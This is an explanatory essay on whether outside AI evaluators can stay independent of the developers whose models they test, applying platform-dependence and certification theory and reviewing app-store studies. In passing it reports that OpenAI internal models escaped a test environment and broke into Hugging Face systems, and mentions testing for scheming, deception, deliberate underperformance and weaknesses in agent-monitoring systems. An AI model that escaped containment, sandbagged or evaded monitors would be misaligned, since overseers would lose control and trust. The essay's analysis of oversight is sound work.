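# Can outside evaluators of AI stay independent of the companies they test?

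## What outside evaluators do and what they need from AI companies

An outside evaluator of AI is an organisation that tests AI models built by somebody else, or reviews how the developer manages their risks. The developers discussed here build the most capable models, and include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An evaluator may try to find out whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, whether it can break into computer networks, whether it deceives its users, and whether the developer would notice if it did. Developers run such tests too, but they also want to release products on schedule, and this conflict of interest is a major reason for asking outsiders to check.

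But outside evaluators need the developer's cooperation. The developer usually decides who may examine an unreleased model, for how long and on what terms, and sometimes pays for the evaluation. This raises the question of how independent evaluators can be of a company they rely on.

The field has not yet settled on its terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "assessment" for all such work, which includes evaluation (measuring the properties of a model or an organisation) and verification (confirming that a particular claim is true). It reserves "audit" for a systematic examination, with deep access to unpublished information, that gives other people grounds to trust a company's claims. In the paper's view, auditing in this sense was not yet an established practice at the end of 2025. It counts one review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, as an early example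 at the lowest of its four levels of assurance. That review, published in October 2025, examined an Anthropic risk report. Several of the paper's authors work for evaluators, including METR, so the paper is partly the profession's view of itself.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts the work by purpose instead. In *confirmation*, outsiders check how the developer ran its own tests and whether its conclusions follow. OpenAI asked for this in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. It had trained a version to be as dangerous as possible to see how bad misuse could get. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the reviewers' comments changed the final procedure. In *robustness* work, evaluators apply their own methods. Apollo Research, for example, looks for scheming, in which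 a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. In *supplementation*, outsiders provide expertise that the developer lacks, acting more as consultants than as a check.

### Types of evaluator

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. METR says on its website that it is funded by donations and has taken no money from AI companies. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, focuses on biological risks, and its Virology Capabilities Test was one of the tests OpenAI used for GPT-5.

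Irregular is a commercial evaluator that specialises in computer security. Accenture, a much larger consulting company, entered the field through its AI business, Faculty, in September 2026, when it agreed to evaluate Anthropic's models from inside Anthropic. Other organisations do research with a public purpose and also take fees from the developers they test. Readers can't reliably infer an organisation's income from its legal form, because OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and each can decline.

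Governments also have evaluators, and the best known are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. State bodies do not need developers' money, but this testing has been voluntary for companies, and most governments struggle to hire and keep experts. The types of evaluator also overlap, since the UK institute is one of METR's donors.

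### Forms of access

The shallowest form of access is the public interface, through which any customer's software can send requests to a model and receive answers. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators had no deeper access in late 2025. Evaluators who use the public interface need no special favour from the developer, but they can test a model only once it is on sale and with its safeguards in place, and they learn little about what happens inside the company.

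Pre-release access lets an evaluator test a model before the public gets it. In a survey answer printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI stated that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model (snapshots saved during development) as well as the final candidates for release. For GPT-5, some testers received versions with fewer safeguards, which show what the model can do when it does not refuse. Others could read the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers, which let them look for signs that it was underperforming on purpose.

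A company may use its most capable model internally for months before selling it, or may never sell it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* therefore examined companies' internal use of AI without waiting for a product launch. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how staff used and monitored them.

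The deepest form of outside evaluation is the embedded assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines this as an assessment in which evaluators have access like an employee's to internal systems, staff and documents, usually on site. According to the paper, METR carried out the first in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A test through a public interface could hardly have found them, because they were in the company's internal systems and not in the model.

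The second case went less smoothly. OpenAI's internal models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another outside group, worked at OpenAI for six days to reconstruct what the models had done. They could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. Working inside a company evidently does not guarantee access to any particular system. Longer arrangements have followed, including one that places six METR staff at Anthropic with company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

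Evaluators with deeper access have more to lose if they offend the developer. One who works in the developer's offices can lose the whole project, while one who uses the public interface loses little.

### Access, money and data

An evaluator may depend on a developer for three things.

*Access* is the ability to run or inspect the system itself. For example, only OpenAI could have supplied the o3 checkpoints. An older METR post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, said the growth of METR's evaluation work would depend partly on whether companies were keen to give the necessary access and whether governments would require it.

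*Money* can come as fees or as support in kind. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work. When Anthropic announced the arrangement, it said that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither existed yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the two companies already had a business relationship to protect before the evaluation began. METR takes no fees, but it uses a significant amount of free computing on the developers' models for evaluations, engineering, and general research.

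*Data* means information that only the developer holds, such as logs of what its agents did, results of internal tests, and figures on how fast research is moving. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR could not have worked out from the models alone how closely each company watched its agents, so it had to ask the companies and rely to some extent on their answers.

An evaluator can depend on AI companies for some of these needs and not others. METR no longer depends much on developers' money, but it still relies on them almost as much as before for access and data. A government institute is in much the same position.

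### Platforms and the firms that depend on them

Research on business platforms has names for the parties in this kind of relationship. When a small company sells a running app through a phone's app store, the phone maker is the *platform owner*. It decides which apps may enter the store, takes a share of each sale and can change the rules. The app company is a *complementor*, a separate firm whose product makes the phone more useful and which needs the phone to reach its customers.

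Now suppose the company has spent five years writing software for this one kind of phone, and its subscribers pay through the store. Leaving would cost it most of its income, and the phone maker knows that, so it won't believe a threat to leave. This is called *lock-in*. The company can lower the risk by *multi-homing*, which means also selling through a rival's store.

An *orchestrator* chooses the members of a network, gives each a task and decides what they may do with the results, which is more than running a shop. A phone maker would be an orchestrator if it set up a health service this way with one running app, one clinic and one maker of heart monitors.

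A developer orchestrates its evaluators in much this sense. It chooses them, has a large say in the scope and timing of their work, and can control what they publish. The Frontier Model Forum describes its members as engaging assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, and recommends giving them only the minimum information necessary. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 required testers to submit publications for written approval, and treated the tester's own work product, and even the terms of the contract, as confidential. Some agreements from 2026 are looser. METR's agreements with the four companies in its pilot gave them no right to approve the final public report, although each could still withhold its own unpublished information.

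The comparison with app makers holds only in part. A trusted evaluation adds value to a model, because business customers and governments want some assurance before they rely on it. But a phone maker nearly always wants the apps on its phones to be good, while an AI company may have mixed feelings about a good evaluation that brings bad news. Working with several companies also protects an evaluator less than it protects an app maker. An evaluator that works with Google, Meta and OpenAI can survive a break with Anthropic, but it cannot examine Anthropic's unreleased models anywhere else.

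### Three parts of independence

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things evaluators need, and explains that they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Full operational independence is hard to achieve when the evaluator works on the company's premises and machines. When judging evidence, it helps to split independence into three freedoms, because an evaluator can have one and lack another, and the loss of each leaves different signs.

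**Freedom from financial pressure** means that an evaluator cannot lose income it relies on because of what it finds. Accounts and conflict-of-interest statements show what share of its revenue comes from one developer and whether it sells that developer anything else. Financial dependence does not prove that the evaluator softened its findings, so the results have to be checked too. If an evaluator reports milder findings about developers that pay it than about those that do not, and a *back-check* (a second, independent measurement of the same thing) finds no such difference between the models, money is the likely explanation.

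**Freedom to choose questions and methods** means that the evaluator decides what to look for and how. If an evaluator publishes its requests, readers can compare what it asked to examine with what it did examine and see where it lost this freedom. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer who refuses a request for information at least tell the evaluator why. Restrictions that an evaluator places on itself are harder to see. METR disclosed that in its 2026 pilot it tried not to invite salient comparisons between the companies, and that its need for good working relationships affected the design of the process and some smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. METR was candid in disclosing this, which outsiders could not otherwise have known. The disclosure is also evidence that a developer can influence an evaluator without giving any instruction. The extreme case is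 *capture*, in which an overseer has come to serve the interests of those it oversees.

**Freedom to publish** means the evaluator can release its findings, including unwelcome ones, without the developer's consent. A *redaction right*, a contractual power to remove information before publication, limits this freedom, but the redactions need not be secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much to discount the conclusions, although they cannot check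 the missing evidence.

Other losses are not marked in this way. In the pilot of early 2026, each company could withdraw silently at any time before it approved the use of its information. If one had withdrawn, the public would have seen a report on three companies, with no explanation of why the fourth was missing.

### Three remedies

Proposals to protect evaluators mostly come down to three:

- *Mandated access*: a law or regulator obliges the developer to admit evaluators, whether or not it likes them.
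- *Pooled funding*: several companies pay into a common fund, and a separate body pays the evaluators from it.
- *Rotation*: the evaluating firm, or the individual in charge, must change after a set period.

Mandated access removes the threat that a company will shut an evaluator out, pooled funding removes the threat of lost fees, and rotation limits how close the evaluator and the company can grow. None of these measures by itself gives an evaluator the right to publish.

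### What different kinds of evidence can prove

*Theory* works out what people would do if they had certain aims and information. For example, it can prove that, under stated conditions, an auditor who fears losing a client will soften bad news. Whether those conditions hold for AI evaluators is a factual question that theory can't settle.

*Experiments* give the best evidence about causes. Researchers change one arrangement, such as who pays the auditor, for a randomly chosen group of firms and keep it the same for the others. Because the firms were chosen at random, the change probably caused any sizeable difference that follows between the two groups. Back-checks can then establish whether the auditors became more truthful or merely harsher. But the firms in such experiments are not AI developers. How far a result applies to AI developers depends on how similar the two situations are,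 and that has to be argued case by case.

When a new law binds some firms but not others, researchers can compare the two groups before and after it takes effect, almost as in an experiment. But legislators tend to act after scandals, which can themselves change behaviour, and they often pass several reforms at once, so it can be hard to isolate the effect of one rule.

*Observation* without any such change can cover thousands of firms and show, say, that auditors with one dominant client report fewer problems, but it cannot easily show why. The client may have pressured the auditor or may have had fewer problems to report.

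Much of the evidence on AI evaluators consists of documents and case reports. Documents such as contracts, policies and funding statements prove what a party is entitled to do. For example, OpenAI's contract excerpts establish that it had a right of approval in 2025, but not how often it refused. Case reports prove that something happened at least once, and often how it happened. They are a poor guide to how common it is, because there is seldom a report when an evaluator drops a criticism to keep its access or a company quietly leaves a project.

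## What theories of dependence and certification predict

Research on platforms takes its idea of power from sociology. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) argued that power is a property of a relationship, not of a person or an organisation. Calling a company powerful therefore means little without saying over whom, because a company that dominates one partner may have to give way to another.

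In Emerson's theory one party, B, depends on another, A, when A can help or hinder something that B wants. B's dependence grows with how much B wants it, and falls with how easily B could get it elsewhere, counting what that would cost. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

A usually needs something from B too, so the same equation also applies with A and B swapped. If B needs A more than A needs B, the difference is A's power advantage.

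Emerson defined A's power over B as the resistance in B that A *could* overcome. This power exists even when A never uses it, and it becomes visible only when A demands something that B would rather not do. A scarcity of recorded threats by AI developers is therefore weak evidence that they lack power over evaluators. The theory predicts the direction of effects but not their size, because Emerson left how need and alternatives combine to later research.

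Emerson gives the example of two children who have only each other to play with, so neither can dictate the games. When a third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them, the child with two friends gradually gets his way more often, although the other has done nothing different and neither need understand why. In the same way, a developer that takes on a second evaluator gains power over the first, even if their contract stays the same. Adding evaluators may improve the testing while weakening each evaluator's position with the developer.

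The weaker party can restore the balance in four ways, which follow from the two variables on each side:

- It can come to want less of what the stronger party offers. An evaluator might do more of its work through public interfaces.
- It can find other sources, for example by working with more developers.
- It can make the stronger party want the relationship more. Emerson thought people often do this by conferring status, and an evaluator with a famous name has some to confer.
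- It can deprive the stronger party of alternatives, usually by forming a coalition with others in its position.

Emerson also described *cost reduction*, in which the weaker party changes its values until the stronger party's demands no longer hurt. This leaves the balance between them unchanged, so the weaker party is just as exposed to the next demand. This may be the theory's most worrying prediction for evaluators, because an evaluator could make a concession and later come to regard it as good judgement. METR's choice not to invite salient comparisons between companies might be a mild example. But the choice might also have been sensible if the companies had supplied information of uneven quality, and an outsider can hardly tell which explanation is right.

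Two experiments that Emerson reported fit the theory. People conformed more to a group when they wanted more strongly to belong to it, and less when other groups were more accepting of them. But the subjects were individuals in small groups, and an evaluator with a board, donors and a publication policy may behave differently.

### How platform owners gain power

*Platform-Dependent Entrepreneurs* (Cutolo and Kenney, 2021) applied Emerson's theory to "complementors," the people and firms that do business through a platform, from app companies to YouTubers. Cutolo and Kenney thought earlier writers hid the inequality between platform owners and complementors by often calling them partners with a common fate. Their earlier working paper, *Dependent Entrepreneurs in the Platform Economy* (2019), objected to the word "ecosystem" for the same reason. A platform owner can decide to take over its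 complementors' role or change what they do, whereas lions cannot do this to gazelles or dung beetles. AI companies and researchers now use "ecosystem" for outside testing too.

The paper traces the platform owner's power to several sources. Buyers and sellers attract each other, so one or two platforms tend to take most of a market. Apple and Google together had 97% of the market for phone operating systems outside China, which left app makers with almost no alternative. The owner also stands between sellers and their customers, often withholding the customers' contact details, and it sees data on every transaction. Its tools make it cheap to start selling, but a seller who has learned them and collected good reviews cannot take the reviews to another platform. The owner also writes the software and the rules, and its contracts let it change the terms without the sellers' consent.

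Success can therefore make a business more exposed to the platform it sells on. A successful shopkeeper owns a reputation and a list of customers that the landlord can't take away in the middle of a lease, whereas a successful platform seller has built most of these assets inside somebody else's system.

Platform owners can also exclude a business for reasons that have little to do with its conduct. When Apple agreed to sell its products on Amazon, Amazon in return removed the listings of independent resellers that Apple had not authorised. An evaluator could similarly lose its work with a developer if the developer signed an agreement with a larger firm that wanted to be the only evaluator.

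Most of the paper's evidence is cases like this one. They show that owners can treat complementors badly, but the measured effects on sellers and app makers are a better guide to how often they do.

### What the weaker side can do

Cutolo and Kenney describe counter-strategies that are mostly versions of Emerson's balancing moves, and they acknowledge that nobody knows which work best. Using more than one platform, or multi-homing, is cheap for a seller who lists the same goods on Amazon and eBay, but expensive for an app maker who has to rewrite software for a second kind of phone. Platform owners also resist it. YouTube, for example, closed the accounts of some creators who had used their videos to promote their streams on Twitch, a rival service.

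Complementors can also seek income from outside the platform. YouTubers sold merchandise, found sponsors and asked viewers for donations through Patreon, a separate site. YouTube responded by removing links to Patreon, buying a company that arranged sponsorships and introducing approved merchandise sellers, who paid YouTube a fee. METR's reliance on donations is a more secure version of the same strategy, since no developer can take a cut of the donations or block them.

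Collective action has occasionally worked. In 2018 AbeBooks, an online bookshop owned by Amazon, excluded booksellers in several countries. Hundreds of other booksellers took down their listings in protest, and AbeBooks gave way. Cutolo and Kenney attribute this to the booksellers' strong sense of a common trade and to their other channels for selling books. Evaluators may also have a sense of a common trade. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that some have proposed minimum conditions for independent work, which is a start on common terms. But evaluators can get access to an unreleased model only through its developer, and those who joined a boycott would have to trust the rest not to take their places. In the United States, competition law adds a risk, because independent businesses that bargain together may look like a cartel.

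The remaining strategy is to bring in the state. A 2019 European Union regulation requires platforms to give business users 15 days' notice of major changes to their contracts, explain the main factors behind their rankings and set up complaint procedures. These rules leave the owner in control of the platform but make the owner's decisions slower and easier to challenge.

### Investments that cannot be reused

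A complementor's alternatives depend partly on what it has already spent. *Towards a theory of ecosystems* (Jacobides, Cennamo and Gawer, 2018) distinguishes generic from nongeneric complements. Tea needs a cup and a tea bag, but any cup will do, so the makers of these generic complements have no need to coordinate. An app written for one operating system is nongeneric. It won't run on another system without changes, so its maker has tied part of its investment to the first. The paper describes such an investment as not fully fungible, meaning the firm cannot move it elsewhere without cost. A firm becomes more attached to one partner as it ties up more of its effort this way.

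Dependence can also be one-sided. An app needs its operating system, but the system works without most apps. Similarly, a pre-release evaluation requires the model, which can run without being evaluated.

An evaluator can use some of its investments, such as a set of virology questions or skill in detecting deception, with any developer's model, but others are useful mainly at one company. When METR's employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system, some of what that person learned about the system's design and whom to ask would have been little use at Google. Embedded assessment therefore produces the most information but also the most lock-in, and both grow with each additional month inside one company.

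Lock-in depends partly on design. Jacobides and colleagues give the example of Nespresso. Ordinary coffee works in any coffee machine, but Nestlé put it in capsules that needed special machines, which tied the machine makers to its system. Developers could reduce lock-in for evaluators by all offering similar access, through similar tools and on similar contracts. An evaluator that lost access to one developer could then use more of its experience at the next. A law that mandated access could require this standardisation, though access to different internal systems would never become wholly generic.

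### When developers also need evaluators

In *Platform-dependent entrepreneurs*, a published reply to Cutolo and Kenney, Tschang (2021) argued that their paper had generalised from platforms that act as intermediaries and depend on what they take from participants. Platform firms may behave better where they and their participants come to depend on each other, or where the owner's position depends less on taking revenue directly from participants. Tschang found examples among sharing-economy platforms, platforms that cultivate a wider range of products and services, and those that build communities.

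Developers clearly meet the revenue condition, because they take no commission from evaluators, and some pay them or give them free computing. That condition addresses an Amazon seller's fear of losing its profit margin, but an evaluator's problem is that the developer may dislike its findings. A developer can dislike them just as much when it has no financial claim on the evaluator.

Mutual dependence is more promising. A developer can't produce independent credibility for itself, however good its own tests are, and by Emerson's reasoning this need gives evaluators power. How much power depends on the developer's alternatives. Evaluators therefore have more power as a group than individually, since losing every credible evaluator would be a serious problem for a developer, but one that lost only one of five could still cite the other four.

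A developer also depends less on an evaluator if it can drop the evaluator without anyone noticing. In METR's pilot of early 2026, companies could withdraw silently, so they did not fully risk the credibility they needed. A public record of which evaluators a developer had admitted, refused or dismissed would make a dismissal more damaging to the developer's credibility without limiting its right to dismiss. Tschang's argument therefore probably holds best for a well-known evaluator with few rivals, whose departure would make news, while the developer's dependence gives a new evaluator little protection.

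### Certifiers paid by the companies they certify

Economists have studied a narrower relationship, in which a seller pays a certifier to tell buyers about a product's quality. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) modeled a certifier that can discover a product's quality fully and choose how much to reveal. In a class of cases, a certifier without competitors does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimum standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade. Intuitively, buyers assume the worst about a product with no certificate, so sellers will pay even for a certificate that reveals very little. Detailed grades would mainly make certification less attractive to sellers of mediocre products.

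The certifier tells the truth in this model, as does everyone else, but the public is worse off because of what the certifier leaves out. An AI evaluator that confirmed only that a system had "met the threshold" could likewise be honest and still leave readers unable to judge how narrowly the system had passed.

Product labels show a similar pattern. *Coarse Grades*, a paper on why certifiers withhold detail, observes that firms such as Underwriters Laboratory, which gives products a pass or a fail, typically keep exact test results confidential. It also compares two American energy labels: the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance has met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its expected energy use and cost. Two labels prove little about causes, but they suggest that a law on AI evaluation should specify what evaluators must publish as well as which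 evaluators developers must admit.

*Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) adds a reason to worry about missing evaluations. In its model, a profit-maximising certifier ensures that some sellers learn the quality of their goods and others do not. Buyers then cannot tell whether a silent seller has bad news or no news, and only part of the information comes out. A developer that publishes no outside evaluation of a model benefits from the same doubt, because outsiders cannot tell whether nobody tested the model or somebody did and the developer stopped the project. Disclosing every evaluation when it begins would remove this doubt.

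Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full revelation. That result does not hold in every market, because competition also lets the seller choose among certifiers. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) models agencies that rate how likely a borrower is to repay. The borrower wants a good rating, so an agency can attract business by understating the risk. The borrower can also shop around and buy only the most favourable ratings, and each extra agency gives it another chance of getting a flattering one.

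Something similar already happens in AI. Dave and colleagues cite research documenting that Meta privately tested 27 variants of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, before it released Llama 4. A developer that tests many versions and publicises the best result gains from luck even if every test is fair. In simulations from the research they cite, testing 20 variants gained a developer about 50 points on the ranking's scale.

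Agencies in the ratings model care about their reputation because investors may stop trusting an agency whose highly rated borrowers default. According to Bolton and colleagues, this concern restrains agencies less when more investors take ratings at face value, or when the expected loss of reputation is smaller. The expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, so even a ruinous scandal deters little if it is very unlikely.

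The chance that anyone will discover a softened AI evaluation depends on its subject. If an evaluator understates what a model can do, outsiders may find out within days of release by testing the model themselves. If it overstates how well a company monitors its internal AI agents, few outsiders can check, and a failure that exposes the error may take years to happen or may never happen. Concern for their reputation should therefore do more to keep evaluators accurate about released models than about internal safety practices, which embedded assessors are there to examine.

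### A worked example

This example, with invented numbers, combines the two bodies of theory. An evaluator's work for a developer is worth 100 a year to the evaluator, counting fees, data and access. The evaluator has found something that would embarrass the developer. A candid report brings a 0.3 chance that the developer will withdraw access for three years. A softened report brings a 0.2 chance of exposure, which would mean a reputational loss of 200 for the evaluator. The evaluator considers only these losses.

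| Situation | Expected loss from candour | Expected loss from softening | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 0.3 × 3 × 100 = 90 | 0.2 × 200 = 40 | Soften |
| Four equal developers, one withdraws | 0.3 × 3 × 25 = 22.5 | 40 | Be candid |
| Four developers, all withdraw together | 0.3 × 3 × 100 = 90 | 40 | Soften |
| One developer, law cuts the chance of withdrawal to 0.05 | 0.05 × 3 × 100 = 15 | 40 | Be candid |

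With these numbers, three equal developers would be enough to make candour the cheaper choice, because the expected loss would be 30. Two would not be enough, because the loss would rise to 45. How evenly the 100 is divided matters as much as the number of developers. If one of the four developers accounted for 60 of the 100, a candid report about it would carry an expected loss of 54, so the evaluator would have reason to soften its reports on that developer while staying candid about the smaller ones.

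Multi-homing also fails if developers act together, even without conspiring. The others may see a candid report and decide that this evaluator is not worth the trouble of hiring. If the chance that the other three follow when one developer withdraws exceeds about 26%, the evaluator again loses less by softening its report.

The three remedies change different parts of the calculation. Mandated access lowers the chance of withdrawal, but for an evaluator with one developer, that chance must fall below about 0.13 before candour carries the smaller expected loss. Pooled funding protects only the part of the 100 that comes from fees. If that is half, the expected loss from candour falls from 90 to 45, which is still more than 40. Rotation shortens the period at stake. An evaluator that must leave in a year anyway has an expected loss of 30, provided it does not hope to be invited back. Better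 detection also helps, since candour carries the smaller expected loss for the evaluator with one developer if the chance of exposure rises above 0.45.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI evaluators, and real people also have consciences and professional standards. The example shows which quantities matter and that modest changes in them can reverse the incentive.

### A simulation of AI evaluation

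Dave and colleagues built a much larger model, which simulates interactions among six AI developers, one evaluator, a regulator, the press, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. In each of 40 rounds, the developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, the evaluator publishes scores, and customers, funders and the regulator react. Depending on the run, either language models or simple rules make the decisions for the developers, funders and regulator.

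The main study concerns secret test questions, which should make it harder for developers to train for the test. In the simulation runs with language models, when the evaluator switched from public to private tests, scores moved closer to customers' satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks and further from it on the other three.

In a small side study, the evaluator is a company that charges developers for each submission and gives those who pay an early hint of how new tests work. The market became more concentrated in 30 pairs of rule-based runs and less concentrated in two pairs that used language models, but the paper treats neither effect as established.

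Neither study tests whether an evaluator can stay independent. Scores come from a formula, so the simulated evaluator cannot soften a result to please a client, and no developer can deny it access after a bad one. The paper also lists the evaluator's reputation among the things it does not model. Future work could add these features, but the results would still depend on assumptions about how likely developers are to retaliate.

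### Where the comparison with platforms breaks down

Developers should have less power over evaluators than platform owners have over app companies, except on subjects where all the material an evaluator needs is internal. Developers control evaluators' access to that material but not to their readers. An app company that is removed from an app store loses its customers there the same day. An evaluator that loses access to a developer's internal material can still reach officials, researchers, journalists and the developer's business customers directly. It can also test released models, publish what its contract allows and tell people that it has lost access.

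Evaluators' contracts also differ from those of platform complementors. Cutolo and Kenney describe terms that almost no complementor can negotiate, and even Spotify struggled to get better ones from Apple. Evaluators are few and usually bargain one by one. METR obtained agreements that gave companies no right to approve its public report, a concession that would be surprising from an app store. Because evaluators bargain individually, a less prominent one may get worse terms without anyone else knowing.

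Many evaluators are also nonprofits, whereas the certifiers in the economic models maximise profit. A nonprofit whose donors value frankness may gain support by publishing bad news. But Emerson's theory applies to anything a party wants, not only money. Staff who believe their access could help prevent a catastrophe may want it more than a consultant wants a fee, and may concede more to keep it. A charitable purpose can therefore reduce an evaluator's dependence on money while increasing its dependence on access.

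Platform owners and AI developers differ most in what they gain from controlling the weaker party. An app maker that obeys the platform owner still makes a useful app, but an evaluator known to obey the developer is worth little to it, because the developer wanted a judgement that others would believe. A far-sighted developer therefore has a reason to leave its evaluators alone that a platform owner lacks. This reason is only as strong as the public's ability to notice when an evaluator goes easy on the developer. Until people notice, a slightly lenient evaluator with a reputation for independence is worth more to the developer than a strict one, and a manager with a product to launch next month may not plan much beyond the launch.

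## What studies of app makers and online sellers found

Most of the large studies of how platform owners treat the businesses that build on or sell through their platforms look at what economists call *entry*, when the owner starts to offer a product that competes with one of those businesses. The nearest counterpart in AI evaluation is a developer building its own version of an outside evaluator's tests. Smaller studies track firms as a platform's access rules change, or over years of dealing with one powerful partner.

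The large studies measure sales, prices and the release of new features, so they can show how dependent firms redirect their effort when a stronger partner acts against them. They don't measure honesty, because app makers don't publish findings about Apple that they could soften. The studies therefore don't show whether a dependent evaluator would also change its findings in the same situation.

### Which products a platform owner copies

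*Competing with Complementors* (Zhu and Liu, 2018) examined 163,853 products that only independent sellers offered on Amazon in June 2013. When Zhu and Liu checked again ten months later, Amazon had begun selling 4,852 of them itself, or about 3%. It tended to choose expensive products that sold well and cost little to ship. The odds that Amazon would start selling a product were 25% higher if the product had an average rating above four stars than if it had no ratings.

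Amazon tended not to start selling products that took sellers more work to sell. Zhu and Liu measured this work by counting the customer questions that sellers answered on the product page. Each additional answer per month was associated with roughly 10% lower odds that Amazon would start selling the product itself. Amazon may have wanted to keep sellers willing to do the work, or to avoid doing it itself. The data cannot separate these motives.

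A developer has similar reasons to copy a respected test that is cheap to run, such as a fixed set of virology questions, and to leave long investigations to outsiders. This is only a plausible guess, since a developer needs many of an evaluator's skills anyway and may be less deterred by cost. Amazon can also sell the same toy as an independent seller, but a developer's tests of its own AI lack the credibility of independent ones. An evaluator could therefore lose technical work, and the fees for it, to in-house tests even though an outside check is still needed.

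Other platform owners choose differently. Leyden (2026), in *Sherlocking*, cites research by Halckenhaeusser and colleagues in which Apple tended to enter app categories with dissatisfied users, little innovation and a few dominant firms. (The title refers to Sherlock, an Apple search tool that took over the functions of an independent app called Watson.)

These choices make the effects of entry harder to measure. An owner may pick products whose sales would have risen anyway, or it may pick a stagnant category and get blamed for a decline that had already begun.

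### How complementors responded

To deal with this problem, Zhu and Liu matched each product that Amazon had started selling with one that it hadn't, but that had seemed about as likely to attract Amazon based on its price, sales, ratings and sellers. By the second round, the products Amazon had started selling were selling better than their matches, and buyers saved an average of $1.84 on shipping. Customers rated the two groups about equally. The original sellers were 6 percentage points more likely to have stopped offering a product if Amazon had started selling it, although more than 40% had stopped in both groups.

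Sellers whose products Amazon had started selling itself cut the number of products they offered on Amazon by 24.1% relative to other sellers. They were also slightly less likely to let Amazon store and ship their other goods. But with only two rounds of data, nobody can check whether the affected sellers were already shrinking before Amazon began competing with them.

Zhu and Liu also calculated how strongly a hidden factor would have to influence Amazon's choices to explain away their results for products. For some results it would have to change the odds of entry by more than 100%, but for others 30% would be enough if the factor also predicted the outcome almost perfectly. A talented buyer's sense of what will sell next year might well change the odds by 30%, but it would hardly predict the outcome that accurately.

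Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, studied what app makers do before the platform's owner enters their market. They identified 31 occasions between 2007 and 2015 when Apple began to compete with makers of iPhone apps. Google entered the same kind of market 84% of the time, and in four-fifths of those cases Apple had entered first. So when Apple had released a product and Google had not, makers of similar Android apps had good reason to expect Google to follow. This method separates the threat of entry from entry itself and does not depend on Google's choice of market. However, it does depend on Apple's choice, and Apple may have picked kinds of app whose prospects were changing on both systems.

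Wen and Zhu's main analysis covers flashlights, podcast players and Guided Access, a feature that locks a device to a single app. Developers facing possible entry by Google cut innovation on the threatened apps by 5.1% and raised those apps' prices by 1.8%, compared with other developers in the same category. They stayed on Android, where they updated their unthreatened apps 4% more and released between 3% and 10% more new ones. Developers whose threatened apps were popular instead increased innovation by 7.8% on those apps and by 15% on their others. Wen and Zhu argue that developers of a popular app can compete for the market if Google stays out, and that the app may attract a buyer if Google enters.

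Google's release of its Photos app in May 2015 led developers of Android photography apps to add new features more often, which most economic models would not have predicted. Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2016), in *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, tracked 1,266 photography apps and 5,700 entertainment apps for three months before and after the release. They used the notes that accompany each update to separate new features from repairs. The monthly probability of a major update rose by 9.6 percentage points for photography apps relative to entertainment apps. That is a large increase, because only 1.8% of monthly observations in the sample included a major update. The final version of the study, by Foerderer and colleagues (2018), reports the same estimate for a slightly smaller sample and also finds that developers released more new photography apps.

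App makers do not appear to have been racing to keep up with Google. If they had been, the ratings of photography apps should have fallen, and the apps whose ratings fell most should have had the most updates, but neither happened. Photography apps received more reviews, and those that gained the most reviews were more likely to have a major update. Foerderer and colleagues concluded that Photos had drawn attention to the whole category, bringing app makers more customers and more suggestions. The evidence from review counts is weaker than the main result, since a major update can itself attract reviews.

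### Why the results differ

The app makers in Wen and Zhu's study were expecting a rival that had not yet launched, so it had brought them no new users. Google Photos, by contrast, got wide press coverage and reached 100 million monthly users within five months. The kind of product probably matters too. Someone with a free flashlight app has little use for another, and Amazon sold the same goods as its sellers, but someone who stores pictures in Google Photos may still want a better app for editing them.

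Google had not announced Photos beforehand, so app makers could not prepare for it, which makes the before-and-after comparison more reliable. But Google may have chosen photography because interest in it was already growing. Photography and entertainment apps had followed similar trends for three months before the release, which makes this less of a concern but doesn't rule it out. And because the study covers only one entry, anything else that happened to photography apps that summer would be counted as an effect of Photos.

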